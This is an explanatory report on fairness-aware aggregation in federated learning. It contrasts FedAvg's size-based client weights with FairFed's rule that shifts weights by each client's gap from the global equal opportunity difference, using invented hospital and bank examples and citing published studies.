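# Fairness-aware aggregation in federated learning: how FairFed differs from FedAvg

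## Federated averaging and the measurement of group fairness

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on records that many organizations or devices hold, without any of them sharing those records. Each holder trains its own copy of the model, and a coordinating computer merges the copies. The standard merging rule, federated averaging (FedAvg), weights each copy by the number of records its holder has. The merged model can be accurate on average and still work worse for women than for men, or for one race than for another. Fairness-aware aggregation tries to narrow such gaps by changing the merging rule. *FairFed* (Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues, 2021) proposed a rule of the same name that takes account of how the model treats demographic groups at each data holder.

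The Cancer AI Alliance uses this kind of training to link Fred Hutch Cancer Center in Seattle with cancer centers in Boston, New York and Baltimore. As Fred Hutch explained in *Sharing AI insights without sharing patient data* (2025), each center can train a model only on its own patients, although the model would work better if it could also learn from patients in the other cities. The records range from age, race and smoking history to genetics and MRI scans, so the centers cannot pool them. Instead, each center trains a copy of the same model on site. According to Dana-Farber, the Boston member, individual clinical data never leave a center's firewalls, and a central component of the platform aggregates what the copies have learned. By March 2026 the alliance was testing eight projects on de-identified records from the four centers, Fred Hutch (2026) reported.

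A client is a data holder, here a cancer center, that trains locally and never uploads its records. The coordinator is called the server, and the shared model it sends out is called the global model. A round is one cycle of sending out the global model, training it at the clients and merging the results. Training usually takes many rounds.

### One round of FedAvg

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2017), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced both the term "federated learning" and FedAvg. They worked at Google and had phones in mind as clients. Their goal is the ordinary goal of supervised training: to find the parameters w (the numbers that define the model) that make the average loss over all records as small as possible, where the loss on a record measures how far the model's prediction is from the truth. If there are n records in all,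 client k holds n_k of them, and F_k(w) is the average loss on that client's records, then the average over everything is

f(w) = Σ_k (n_k / n) F_k(w).

Grouping the records by client changes how the sum is written but not its value. FedAvg weights each client's average by its share of the records, n_k/n, because an unweighted average would count a record at a small client more than one at a large client. This gives FedAvg a kind of equality, since every record counts the same whichever client holds it.

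To minimize f(w) without seeing the records, the server and the clients repeat four steps:

1. The server picks a random fraction C of the K clients and sends them the current global model.
2. Each chosen client splits its records into batches of size B and adjusts the model on one batch after another, making E full passes over its data (E "local epochs").
3. Each chosen client sends back its adjusted model w_k, and no records.
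4. The server replaces the global model with the weighted average w = Σ_k (n_k / n) w_k.

McMahan and colleagues write the sum in step 4 over all K clients, although only the chosen clients return a model. For the weights to add up to 1, n must count only the chosen clients' records.

If each client makes a single adjustment to the model using all its records at once, the weighted average of the resulting parameters is exactly what one adjustment on the pooled data would have produced, because the gradient of f (the direction in which to move the parameters) is the same weighted sum of the clients' gradients. This equivalence no longer holds when clients make several local adjustments, and McMahan and colleagues warn that for neural networks the averaged model could in principle be arbitrarily bad. In their experiments, averaging worked well when the copies started from the same parameters,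 as they do in each round of FedAvg.

FedAvg reduces communication, which is slow and expensive for phones. With images distributed to clients at random, a network for recognizing handwritten digits needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy when clients made a single adjustment per round, and 20 rounds when they trained for five local epochs on batches of ten. When McMahan and colleagues gave most clients images of only two digits, the same methods needed 483 and 229 rounds, a smaller saving. Heterogeneity, the degree to which clients' data differ, was thus a difficulty for FedAvg from the start, before anyone asked how the resulting model treats different groups of people.

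In FedAvg, a client's aggregation weight is its share in the server's average, and it depends only on record counts. If four hospitals with 6,000, 2,500, 1,000 and 500 records all take part, their weights are 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. The largest hospital's weight would still be 0.60 if its copy of the model missed half of the women who are ill, or if all its patients were men. Ezzeldin and colleagues start from the problem that, if training at the large clients yields biased models, the weighted average exaggerates the contribution of those models.

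A client's size also affects its local training. Erraji, Perrot and Bellet (2026) point out in *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* that a client with more records makes more adjustments per epoch when the batch size is fixed. With E = 5 and B = 50, the hospital with 6,000 records makes 600 adjustments in a round and the one with 500 records makes 50. The large hospital's copy has usually moved further towards its own data by the time the server averages, and it also gets the larger weight. Erraji and colleagues nonetheless describe FedAvg as the default algorithm in federated learning today.

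### Measuring the gap between two groups

To measure how much worse a model treats one group than another, researchers need a recorded trait that defines the groups, such as sex or race. This trait is called a sensitive attribute and written A. In the simplest case it has two values, with A=1 for the privileged group and A=0 for the other. Y is a person's true outcome and Ŷ is the model's prediction. Both are 0 or 1, where 1 is the positive outcome.

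In this example, which uses invented counts, a model selects patients for a follow-up program. Y=1 means that a patient needs follow-up, Ŷ=1 means that the model selects the patient, and A=1 means that the patient is a man.

| | Men (A=1) | Women (A=0) |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 500 |
| Need follow-up (Y=1) | 400 | 100 |
| Need it, and the model selects them | 320 | 60 |
| Do not need follow-up (Y=0) | 600 | 400 |
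| Do not need it, but the model selects them | 60 | 40 |
| Selected in total (Ŷ=1) | 380 | 100 |

The true positive rate is the share of people with Y=1 for whom the model also predicts 1. For men it is 320/400 = 0.80 and for women 60/100 = 0.60. The equal opportunity difference, or EOD, subtracts one from the other:

EOD = Pr(Ŷ=1 | A=0, Y=1) − Pr(Ŷ=1 | A=1, Y=1) = 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20.

A woman who needs follow-up is 20 percentage points less likely to get it than a man who needs it. The statistical parity difference, or SPD, leaves need aside and compares how often the model selects anyone at all:

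SPD = Pr(Ŷ=1 | A=0) − Pr(Ŷ=1 | A=1) = 100/500 − 380/1,000 = 0.20 − 0.38 = −0.18.

This report follows the convention of Ezzeldin and colleagues, who subtract the rate for group A=1 from the rate for group A=0. Zero is fair, a negative value means that group A=0 does worse, and a positive value means that it does better. Other researchers drop the sign. *Fairis* (2026), a later proposal for fairness-aware aggregation, uses a range of 0 to 1 for both metrics, so an EOD of 0.20 there could mean a disadvantage to either group.

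EOD and SPD can disagree sharply. A perfect model would select exactly the 400 men and 100 women who need follow-up. Its EOD would be 0, but its SPD would be 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20, slightly worse than the flawed model's, because a smaller share of women than men in this population need the program. If the flawed model kept its choices for men but selected 190 women at random, it would select 38% of each group and its SPD would be 0. However, only about 38 of the 100 women who need follow-up would get it, and EOD would fall to about −0.42.

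Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, made both points against statistical parity (which they call demographic parity) and proposed equal opportunity as a replacement. In their lending example, equal opportunity requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. Salazar, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, still consider metrics like statistical parity valuable where the aim is equal representation or the correction of systemic bias. EOD also has a weakness that can be easy to miss in the loan example, because it treats the label Y as correct. If doctors have long failed to diagnose a condition in women, many women who need follow-up are labelled Y=0, and EOD leaves them out.

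Later studies of FairFed report two more metrics. Equalized odds, also from Hardt and colleagues, requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates (the share of people with Y=0 for whom the model predicts 1). In the table, the false positive rate is 0.10 for both groups, so equalized odds is violated only because the true positive rates differ. Calibration requires that a given risk score correspond to the same outcome rate in every group. In the example from *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), this means that white and black defendants with a score of 7 reoffend at comparable rates.

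For a model that gives only yes-or-no predictions, calibration means that a yes is equally reliable in every group, and that a no is too. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When the Server Steps In*, measure only the reliability of a yes and call it calibration. They calculate the share of positive predictions that are correct, for each group and overall, and report the largest difference between a group's share and the overall share. In the table, 84% of the selected men and 60% of the selected women need follow-up, and 79% of everyone selected does, so the score is 0.19.

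No method makes all these numbers zero in realistic conditions. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a risk score cannot be calibrated within each group and also have the same average across groups for positive cases and for negative cases, unless prediction is perfect or the groups have the same share of positive cases. Here 40% of men and 20% of women need follow-up. An aggregation rule based on EOD may therefore fail to improve calibration or make it worse, and reporting only one metric can easily mislead.

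### Fairness between groups and fairness between clients

The phrase "fair federated learning" most often refers to something other than demographic groups. Salazar and colleagues searched for works with "federated" and a word such as "fair" or "bias" in the title. They found 231, of which 48, published up to March 2025, dealt specifically with group fairness. Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness*, distinguish seven notions, some of which concern how to pay clients for taking part. The one that readers most easily confuse with group fairness is client-level fairness, in the sense of similar model performance at every client. Salazar and colleagues illustrate it with a loan model that several banks train together and that works well for the large banks and poorly for the small ones. (Mukhtiar and colleagues use "client-level fairness"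 for an equal chance to take part in training, which is a different matter.)

An early method of this type is agnostic federated learning. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, asked why the pooled records should be the right target at all, since the people who use a finished model may differ from the people whose devices happened to supply the data. They let the mixture of clients vary and train the model to do as well as possible on the worst mixture:

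minimize over w the maximum over λ of Σ_k λ_k F_k(w),

where the λ_k are non-negative and add up to 1. If λ can be any such mixture, the worst case always puts all the weight on the client with the highest loss, so the method protects the worst-off client.

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, found that too rigid and proposed q-FFL, an objective with a dial:

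minimize over w the sum Σ_k (p_k / (q+1)) F_k(w)^(q+1), with p_k = n_k/n as the usual choice.

Setting q = 0 gives FedAvg's objective. For larger q, each client's influence on the model is multiplied by its loss to the power q. A client with a loss of 0.4 counts for twice as much per record as one with a loss of 0.2 when q = 1, and four times as much when q = 2. A very large q approaches the worst-client objective of Mohri and colleagues. Li and colleagues cut the variance of accuracy across devices by 45% on average in their experiments, while average accuracy stayed the same.

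Erraji and colleagues argue against equalizing losses across clients when some have noisier data than others, because the model can then reach equality only by performing badly on clients with cleaner data. They prefer to equalize the gap between the global model's loss on each client's data and the lowest loss that client could have reached by training on its own data alone.

None of this guarantees fairness between men and women. Suppose that every hospital in a federation has patients in the proportions of the table above, and that the model performs the same at each. The model is right for about 85% of patients at every hospital, which is perfect client-level fairness, but its EOD is −0.20 at every hospital. Comparing accuracy by sex would not reveal the problem either, since the model is right for 86% of men and 84% of women. Conversely, a model may have an EOD of 0 over all records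 and still be much less accurate at one small hospital than elsewhere.

Fairness between clients and fairness between groups coincide when each client holds data from only one group. Li and colleagues note that if devices fall naturally into groups that share an attribute, the objective they propose becomes a loose form of accuracy parity between groups. Mohri and colleagues go further with what they call good-intent fairness, which replaces clients with protected classes and minimizes the loss of the worst-off class. They add that this cannot remove bias already present in the data. But in a federation of hospitals or banks, nearly every client serves both men and women, and a rule based only on each client's overall loss cannot distinguish between them.

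FairFed aims for group fairness by adjusting the clients' weights. It keeps FedAvg's round and starts from the weights n_k/n, but changes them every round. A client gains weight when the gap between the EOD (or SPD) on its own records and the value on all clients' records together is smaller than is typical among the clients, and loses weight when the gap is larger.

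## Why fair clients can add up to an unfair model

FairFed compares each client's EOD with the EOD on all clients' records because the two can be very different. A model can treat men and women equally at every hospital in a federation but very unequally across the federation as a whole. This limits what the hospitals can achieve by each correcting its own training. FedAvg can also produce disparity more directly, because it minimizes the same average loss as training on pooled records and gives large clients large weights.

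### Disparity from the pooled objective

If a hospital group pooled all its records in one database, it would train its model to minimize the average loss over those records. FedAvg's objective f(w) is the same average loss. If the pooled model misses more ill women than ill men, a model trained with FedAvg that reaches the same minimum will too.

Such a gap can arise without any error in the data, because a larger group contributes more to the average. In the invented follow-up program, the model selects 320 of the 400 men who need follow-up and 60 of the 100 women. If a small change to the parameters made it select ten more of these women and twelve fewer of these men, the true positive rates would become 0.70 for women and 0.77 for men, and EOD would shrink from −0.20 to −0.07. But the model would make two more mistakes in total, so training that counts every mistake equally would not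 make the change.

When each client makes one update per round using all its records, FedAvg matches pooled training exactly. For longer local training, *Widening the Network Mitigates the Impact of Data Heterogeneity on FedAvg* (Jian and Liu, 2025) proves that the effect of heterogeneity shrinks as a neural network's layers get wider. At infinite width the effect vanishes, and FedAvg generalizes as well as pooled training with the same number of steps. The theorem concerns overall performance, but a federated model that behaves like the pooled one would presumably have the same disparity.

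Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, used census data to compare small, ordinary networks trained on each client's records alone, on the pooled records, and with FedAvg. The networks predicted income, public health coverage and employment, and the 51 clients were the 50 US states and Puerto Rico, with 1,000 training records each. The researchers also trained models to predict age from celebrity photographs divided among clients at random. Their measure of disparity, based on equalized odds, is the largest difference between any two groups in the rate of positive predictions among people with the same true label (Y=1 or Y=0). They calculated it on each client's own test records and averaged over clients.

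| Task and sensitive attribute | Each client alone | Pooled records | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Income, sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Health coverage, race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Health coverage, sex | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Employment, race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |
| Employment, sex | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Age from photographs, sex | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.264 |

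Chang and Shokri conclude that federated learning adds bias beyond that of pooled training. Their results support this for income and the photographs, but for health coverage and employment, FedAvg was about as fair as pooled training or slightly fairer. Even for income and sex, the difference between FedAvg and pooled training (0.021) is smaller than the standard deviation of the pooled result across five runs (0.030).

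### How biased clients affect the others

Every census client in this experiment had the same number of records, so FedAvg weighted them equally, and unequal weights could not explain any bias that spread between them. To trace that spread in the income task, Chang and Shokri recalculated each round's average without one client's local model, measured how the disparity on another client's records changed, and added up the changes over all rounds. Clients whose own models were the most biased raised the disparity at other clients throughout training, and the least biased clients lowered it. As a result, clients with a large bias of their own got a fairer model from FedAvg than they could train alone, while clients with little bias got a less fair one. Most clients got a less fair model when the sensitive attribute was sex.

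The bias was concentrated in a small part of the network. Sex was one of the model's inputs, and 104 of the 1,792 parameters that Chang and Shokri examined acted directly on it. Local training at the biased clients made these parameters larger, and averaging carried the increase into the global model. Multiplying the 104 parameters by 0.1 after training reduced the disparity from 0.198 to 0.05, while accuracy fell only from 0.785 to 0.779. Multiplying them by 10 raised the disparity to 0.96. This repair works only if sex is an input. If a developer leaves it out, the model can still infer it from correlated inputs, a case Chang and Shokri left to future work.

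### One client with most of the weight

Where clients differ in size, FedAvg's weights can also hand control of the global model to one of them. Ezzeldin and colleagues give an example with Adult, a dataset in which the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They divided the records among five clients by drawing random shares of each group from a Dirichlet distribution, whose setting α controls how uneven the shares are. With α = 0.1, which makes clients very different, one client received 29,967 of the 36,177 records, 99.6% of them from group A=1. Its weight under FedAvg is about 83%. Another client held 4,196 of the 5,054 records from group A=0, which is also 83%, and its weight is only 12%. (Ezzeldin and colleagues give the attribute as sex, but group A=0 makes up 14% of these records and women are about a third of Adult, so the counts may refer to another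 attribute.)

If each client made a single adjustment per round, these weights would be exactly right for the pooled objective, and group A=0 would account for 14% of each step. In practice, clients usually make more than one. The largest client then adjusts its copy many times on data in which only 0.4% of records come from group A=0, and that copy makes up most of the new global model. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) calls the result "aggregation bias", meaning that the model reflects the dominant clients and performs poorly for smaller, less represented ones.

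The size of this effect on EOD is uncertain. On the Adult dataset, Ezzeldin and colleagues found that FedAvg's EOD was nearly the same when clients were very different (−0.174) as when they were almost identical (−0.180), so most of the disparity evidently came from the pooled objective. Weighting clients by size does more harm to attempts to correct unfairness, because a correction at a small client has little influence on the average.

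### Fair at every client, unfair overall

Global fairness is a fairness metric, such as EOD, calculated over all clients' records together. Local fairness is the same metric calculated on one client's records. If every client's records come from the same distribution, the two differ only by chance. Otherwise they can differ by almost any amount. The table shows this with two clients, counting only people with Y=1 because EOD depends only on them.

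| | Positives, A=1 | Positives, A=0 | Model's decision | EOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 99 | 1 | accepts all | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Client 2 | 1 | 99 | rejects all | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Both together | 100 | 100 | accepts 99 with A=1 and 1 with A=0 | 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98 |

Each client could truthfully report a perfect EOD, yet overall a qualified person from group A=1 is almost certain to succeed and one from group A=0 is almost certain to fail. A single model can behave this way at both clients if its inputs include something that differs between them, such as a postcode.

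A short formula shows when this can happen. Let q_0k be the share of all positives from group A=0 that client k holds, and q_1k the same for group A=1. If the model is fair at every client, both groups have the same true positive rate t_k at client k, and the global value is

EOD = Σ_k (q_0k − q_1k) t_k.

In the example, the sum is (0.01 − 0.99) × 1 + (0.99 − 0.01) × 0 = −0.98. It can differ from zero only if clients hold different shares of the two groups and the model accepts people at different rates at different clients. The disparity then comes from how the groups are distributed across clients, and no client can detect it from its own records.

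The same formula works for SPD if q_0k and q_1k are client k's shares of all people in each group and t_k is the rate at which the model selects people at client k. It then gives the largest SPD a model could have while being perfectly fair at every client. This maximum is 0.94 for the Adult split with α = 0.1. Ezzeldin and colleagues also publish a milder split with α = 10, for which the maximum is 0.18.

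*Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for a class of metrics that includes EOD, SPD and a form of calibration, a model can have no disparity at any client and a global disparity arbitrarily close to the maximum. A model with no global disparity can also have a large disparity at every client. So no fixed weighted average of the clients' values always equals the global value. In the two-client example, any average of the local EODs is 0. *Fairis* makes the same point about averages weighted by client size. FairFed therefore needs more from the clients than their local EODs to calculate the global EOD.

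Wang and colleagues also proved a bound that is reassuring when clients resemble each other. If no client's EOD is larger than a in absolute value, the global EOD is at most a + h, where h measures heterogeneity. Specifically, h is the largest proportional difference between any client's ratio of A=0 positives to A=1 positives and the same ratio in the pooled records. If every client's ratio is within 10% of the pooled ratio, h is at most 0.1. The bound quickly becomes useless as clients diverge. SPD can never exceed 1, but in the SPD version of the bound, which counts everyone rather than just positives, h is about 126 for the Adult split with α = 0.1 and 1.6 for the split with α = 10.

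### Which kind of fairness matters

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a college that has two departments. Department A accepts 20% of both its male and its female applicants, and department B accepts 80% of both. Of 100 women, 90 apply to A and 10 to B, while of 100 men, 10 apply to A and 90 to B. Overall, the college accepts 26% of the women and 74% of the men, an SPD of −0.48.

Neither department at this college prefers men, and the gap reflects where people apply. That is a weaker defense when people have little choice of client. If a lending model rejects nearly everyone at a bank whose customers are mostly women, rejecting the few men there too does not help the women.

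Ezzeldin and colleagues treat global fairness as the goal. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoGoFair*, consider local fairness essential because clients use the finished model on their own populations. Duan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning*, argue that a hospital network needs both, because the law requires the network to be fair to everyone it serves, and each hospital must be fair to its own patients.

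The two goals can conflict, and Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, worked out how. They measure disparity by mutual information, the number of bits that a person's prediction gives about that person's group. This lets them split disparity into parts that cannot be negative:

- Global disparity = unique disparity + redundant disparity
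- Local disparity = unique disparity + masked disparity

Unique disparity is the part that local and global disparity share. It is the only kind present when men and women are spread evenly over the clients and the model prefers men everywhere. Redundant disparity arises when knowing a person's client helps predict both their group and the model's decision. Hamman and Dutta give the example of two lenders, one with 90% women and the other with 90% men, and a model that rejects everyone at the first and approves everyone at the second. In this example, local disparity is zero and global disparity is 0.53 bits. Masked disparity arises when biases cancel, as when a model approves only men at one lender and only women at another. If both lenders have equal numbers of men and women, global disparity is zero and local disparity is 1 bit, the maximum.

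Global disparity stays above zero whenever redundant disparity is above zero, even if every client has removed all of its own local disparity. Redundant disparity disappears if each client has the same proportions of the two groups, but a client such as a hospital cannot change who lives nearby. Hamman and Dutta trained models with FedAvg on the Adult dataset, divided between two clients. Unique disparity was highest when both clients had about the same share of women. As the shares moved apart, unique disparity fell and the other two parts grew.

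### Why local debiasing can fail

The simplest way to make federated learning fairer is local debiasing, in which each client applies a fairness correction during its own training and the server runs FedAvg as usual. No client has to give the server any information about its groups. One common correction is reweighting, which Kamiran and Calders proposed in 2012 for ordinary training. It gives a record with group a and outcome y the weight

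Pr(A=a) × Pr(Y=y) / Pr(A=a, Y=y),

so that in the weighted data the outcome no longer depends on the group.

Suppose the college trains a model on its past admissions, with each department as a client and admission as Y=1. Within each department, men and women have the same acceptance rate, so the formula gives every record a weight of 1 and local reweighting changes nothing. FedAvg then trains on data in which 74% of men and 26% of women were admitted. With counts from both departments, which neither has alone, the formula would give each admitted woman a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.13 = 1.92 and each rejected woman 0.68.

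The same thing happens when a client has records from only one group, because Pr(A=a) is then 1 and all the weights are again 1. Ezzeldin and colleagues tested this case on Adult, with two clients that had only women's records and three that had only men's, and local reweighting did no better than FedAvg. The problem is milder when a client has very few people from one group. The largest client in the Adult split with α = 0.1 has 128 people from group A=0. If a quarter of them have high incomes, the group's true positive rate is calculated from 32 people, and changing one prediction shifts it by about three percentage points. In a similar split of COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, one client has 3,286 people from one group and one person from the other.

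Local corrections can also be lost when the server averages the models, because the average is a different model that nobody has corrected. Averaging the parameters of linear models at least averages the scores they give each person, but this is not true of neural networks in general. Zhang and colleagues consider it uncertain whether a local model's correction survives aggregation, especially in deep networks, and *Fairis* warns that aggregation can undo it. Repeating the correction every round does not guarantee a fair result either, because the clients' data still differ, as Andrey, Erraji and Perrot point out in *Fairness-aware Reweighting in Federated Learning*. *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026) extends the concern to large pretrained models that clients adapt to their own data. It argues that when clients are biased in different directions, averaging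 their updates can produce more bias than any one of them had.

This does not mean that local debiasing always fails. Wang and colleagues compared one form of it, local reweighting, with plain FedAvg on ten clients, repeating each experiment 20 times. On CelebA, a set of photographs, the task was to detect smiles and the groups were men and women. On Adult, the groups were white and non-white people. The table gives the size of the global EOD in percentage points.

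| Dirichlet α | CelebA, FedAvg | CelebA, local reweighting | Adult, FedAvg | Adult, local reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 1.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 5.7 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.5 |

On CelebA, local reweighting removed most of the disparity and left less of it when clients were more alike, as the theory predicts. On Adult, it made EOD worse, most of all when clients were nearly identical, so heterogeneity cannot be the explanation. Reweighting breaks the link between group and outcome in the training data, but that does not guarantee equal true positive rates across groups. It did reduce SPD on Adult, from 4.7 to 2.9 points at α = 100. A correction can therefore fail because it targets the wrong metric, even when local and global fairness agree.

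In 2025, Zhang and colleagues compared FCFL, a method for local fairness, with FedFB, a method for global fairness, and found that as clients' data became more heterogeneous, each method became much worse at the other's goal. That year, both they and Duan and colleagues addressed this by adjusting the model's decisions after training to keep both kinds of disparity within set limits. Duan and colleagues also calculated the minimum loss of accuracy needed to meet such limits. In their experiments, the adjustment was about as fair as the best earlier methods, lost less accuracy, and reduced communication by 20% and computation by 33%.

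## How FairFed sets each client's weight

FairFed starts from FedAvg's weights and changes them every round according to each client's fairness gap. If F_k is the model's EOD on the client's own records and F_global is its EOD on all clients' records together, the gap is

Δ_k = |F_global − F_k|.

The rule compares each gap with the average gap of the K clients, Δ̄ = (Δ_1 + … + Δ_K) / K. If ω_k is a client's weight, then

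new ω_k = old ω_k − β (Δ_k − Δ̄),

after which the server divides every weight by the sum of the weights so that they add up to 1. In the first round the old weight is n_k/n. Gaps below the average therefore raise a client's weight. The fairness budget β sets how much weight a given difference moves. The same formula works with SPD in place of EOD.

### The steps of a round

Before training, the server collects two totals for the whole federation, the share of records that are positives from group A=0 and the share that are positives from group A=1. Each round then has seven steps:

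1. The server sends the current global model to all clients.
2. Each client runs this model on its own records, without changing it, and calculates its local EOD and accuracy.
3. The server combines the clients' contributions into the global EOD and the global accuracy and sends both back. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, shows it only the sums.
4. Each client calculates its gap Δ_k, and the server forms the average gap.
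5. Each client's weight changes by −β(Δ_k − Δ̄).
6. Each client trains the model on its own records, normally with some form of local debiasing.
7. The server adds up the trained copies, each multiplied by its client's weight, and divides by the sum of the weights. The result is the next global model.

Steps 1, 6 and 7 also occur in FedAvg. FairFed adds steps 2 to 5, which require an extra pass over each client's data and some extra messages. FedAvg can use a random fraction of the clients in each round, but the algorithm that Ezzeldin and colleagues published uses all K clients every round. It doesn't specify what to do when a client misses a round and so has no current gap.

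In step 2, each client measures the global model it has just received, not the copy it is about to train. Its weight in a given round therefore depends on how the previous global model treats its records. If the client's own training goes badly wrong, its weight will not reflect this in the same round. In *Fairis*, by contrast, each client scores the copy it has just trained and sends the score along with it. The FairFed paper also includes a prose summary of the round that puts local training first, but the order makes no difference because training does not affect the measurements.

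(Anyone who looks up the paper will find that its formula for the local EOD has the same group in both terms, which would make every local EOD zero. This is a misprint, and the two terms should refer to A=0 and A=1.)

A client has no local EOD if, for example, none of its positives belong to group A=0, because that group then has no true positive rate. FairFed then uses accuracy, and the gap becomes |Acc_k − Acc_global|, where Acc_k is the share of the client's records that the model classifies correctly and Acc_global is the same share over all records. FairFed puts these accuracy gaps on the same scale as other clients' EOD gaps, although a 0.05 difference in accuracy is not obviously comparable to a 0.05 difference in EOD. If every client has records from only one group, as in the federation with two all-female and three all-male clients, no client has a local EOD. Every weight then depends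 on accuracy alone, so the sensitive attribute has no effect.

### A worked example with three banks

Cohen's *Training Algorithms To Make Fair Decisions Using Private Data* explains FairFed using the example of banks that assess loan applicants with machine learning. In the invented example below, three banks train such a model together. Y=1 means the applicant would repay, Ŷ=1 means the model approves the loan, and group A=0 is women. The last three rows give the weights each rule would use in the first round.

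| | Bank 1 | Bank 2 | Bank 3 | All banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Women who would repay | 500 | 300 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Of these, approved | 300 | 210 | 160 | 670 |
| Men who would repay | 1,000 | 400 | 100 | 1,500 |
| Of these, approved | 800 | 320 | 80 | 1,200 |
| EOD | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.13 |
| Fairness gap | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.13 | average 0.077 |
| Weight, FedAvg (β = 0) | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 1 |
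| Weight, FairFed, β = 0.1 | 0.601 | 0.305 | 0.095 | 1 |
| Weight, FairFed, β = 1 | 0.607 | 0.347 | 0.047 | 1 |

At every bank, the model approves 80% of the men who would repay. It approves 60% of the women who would repay at Bank 1, 70% at Bank 2, 80% at Bank 3, and 67% over all banks, so the global EOD is 0.67 − 0.80 = −0.13.

Bank 2 has the smallest gap, because its EOD of −0.10 is only 0.03 away from the global value. The average gap is (0.07 + 0.03 + 0.13) / 3 = 0.077. With β = 1, the three new weights are:

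- Bank 1: 0.600 − (0.070 − 0.077) = 0.607
- Bank 2: 0.300 − (0.030 − 0.077) = 0.347
- Bank 3: 0.100 − (0.130 − 0.077) = 0.047

Bank 3 loses more than half of its weight even though it treats women and men equally, because the rule measures distance from the global value, not zero. Bank 1, where women do worst, gains a little weight. With β = 0.1, the changes are a tenth as large, and the weights are almost the same as FedAvg's.

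The size of a correction does not depend on the size of the client. When β = 1, a gap 0.05 above the average lowers any client's weight by 0.05. That is half of Bank 3's weight and a twelfth of Bank 1's, so small clients' weights change proportionally far more than large clients'.

Even large changes in weight may have a modest effect on the global model in a single round. Suppose one parameter has the values 0.5, 0.8 and 1.4 in the banks' copies after local training. FedAvg would set it to 0.68 in the next global model, and FairFed with β = 1 would set it to 0.646.

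The average of the local EODs, weighted by records, is 0.6 × (−0.20) + 0.3 × (−0.10) + 0.1 × 0 = −0.15, which differs from the global −0.13. When *Fairis* analyses FairFed, it uses a weighted average of the absolute local EODs as the global value and attributes this method to FairFed. With 0.15 as the global value, the gaps would be 0.05, 0.05 and 0.15, and the weights would be 0.633, 0.333 and 0.033. Bank 1 would then gain as much weight as Bank 2, whereas under the published rule nearly all of the weight that Bank 3 loses goes to Bank 2. Two implementations called FairFed can therefore behave differently on the same data.

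### Why the weights still add up to 1

The corrections cancel out, since Δ̄ is the plain average of the gaps:

Σ_k (Δ_k − Δ̄) = Σ_k Δ_k − K Δ̄ = 0.

Each update shifts weight between clients without changing the total, which starts at 1, so dividing the weights by their sum changes nothing. The total stays the same only because the average counts each client equally, whatever its size. If the server weighted the average by each client's number of records, the average would be 0.064 in the example, the corrected weights would add up to 0.962, and the server would have to divide them by their sum.

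With β = 0, the correction is zero in every round, so the weights stay at n_k/n and the server computes the same average as FedAvg. Clients may still debias locally in step 6, so FairFed with β = 0 is plain FedAvg only if they use ordinary local training. If they use local reweighting, it is the same method as FedAvg with local reweighting, which Ezzeldin and colleagues use as a baseline. The weights also stay at n_k/n for any β if all the gaps are equal. This is nearly true when the clients' records are very similar, since every local EOD is then close to the global one.

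### How the corrections accumulate

Each update starts from the previous round's weight, so the corrections add up over time. After T rounds, client k's weight is

n_k/n − β × [the sum over rounds 1 to T of (Δ_k − Δ̄)].

A client's size sets only its starting weight, and the influence of the gaps grows with the number of rounds. Suppose five clients of equal size each start with a weight of 0.20, and one of them has a gap that is always 0.01 above the average. With β = 1, that client loses 0.01 of weight per round, and after 20 rounds, the number Ezzeldin and colleagues used for the Adult dataset, its weight is zero. If its gap were above the average in half of the rounds and equally far below it in the other half, its weight would end at 0.20. Although β is called a budget, it scales the change in each round and does not limit the total change over training.

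The gaps also change during training. FairFed has a feedback loop that FedAvg lacks, in which the new weights affect the next global model, the clients measure that model's EOD, and those measurements affect the next set of weights.

The formula can produce a negative weight, which would move the global model away from that client's copy. According to *Fairis*, the standard implementation sets negative weights to zero, so the weights no longer sum to 1. For example, if an update produced the weights 0.62, 0.41 and −0.03, setting the last one to zero would leave a total of 1.03. Dividing each weight by that total would give 0.602, 0.398 and 0.

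The FairFed paper is slightly inconsistent about which weights carry forward to the next round. The formula uses the weights before they are divided by their sum, while the step-by-step algorithm in the preprint uses them after division. The two give the same result as long as the weights sum to 1, but they differ once an implementation sets any weight to zero. In the example, the two remaining clients would start the next round from 0.62 and 0.41 under the formula, and from 0.602 and 0.398 under the algorithm.

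### The formula in the early draft

An early draft of the paper had a different rule, in which the new weight is proportional to

(n_k/n) × exp(−β Δ_k).

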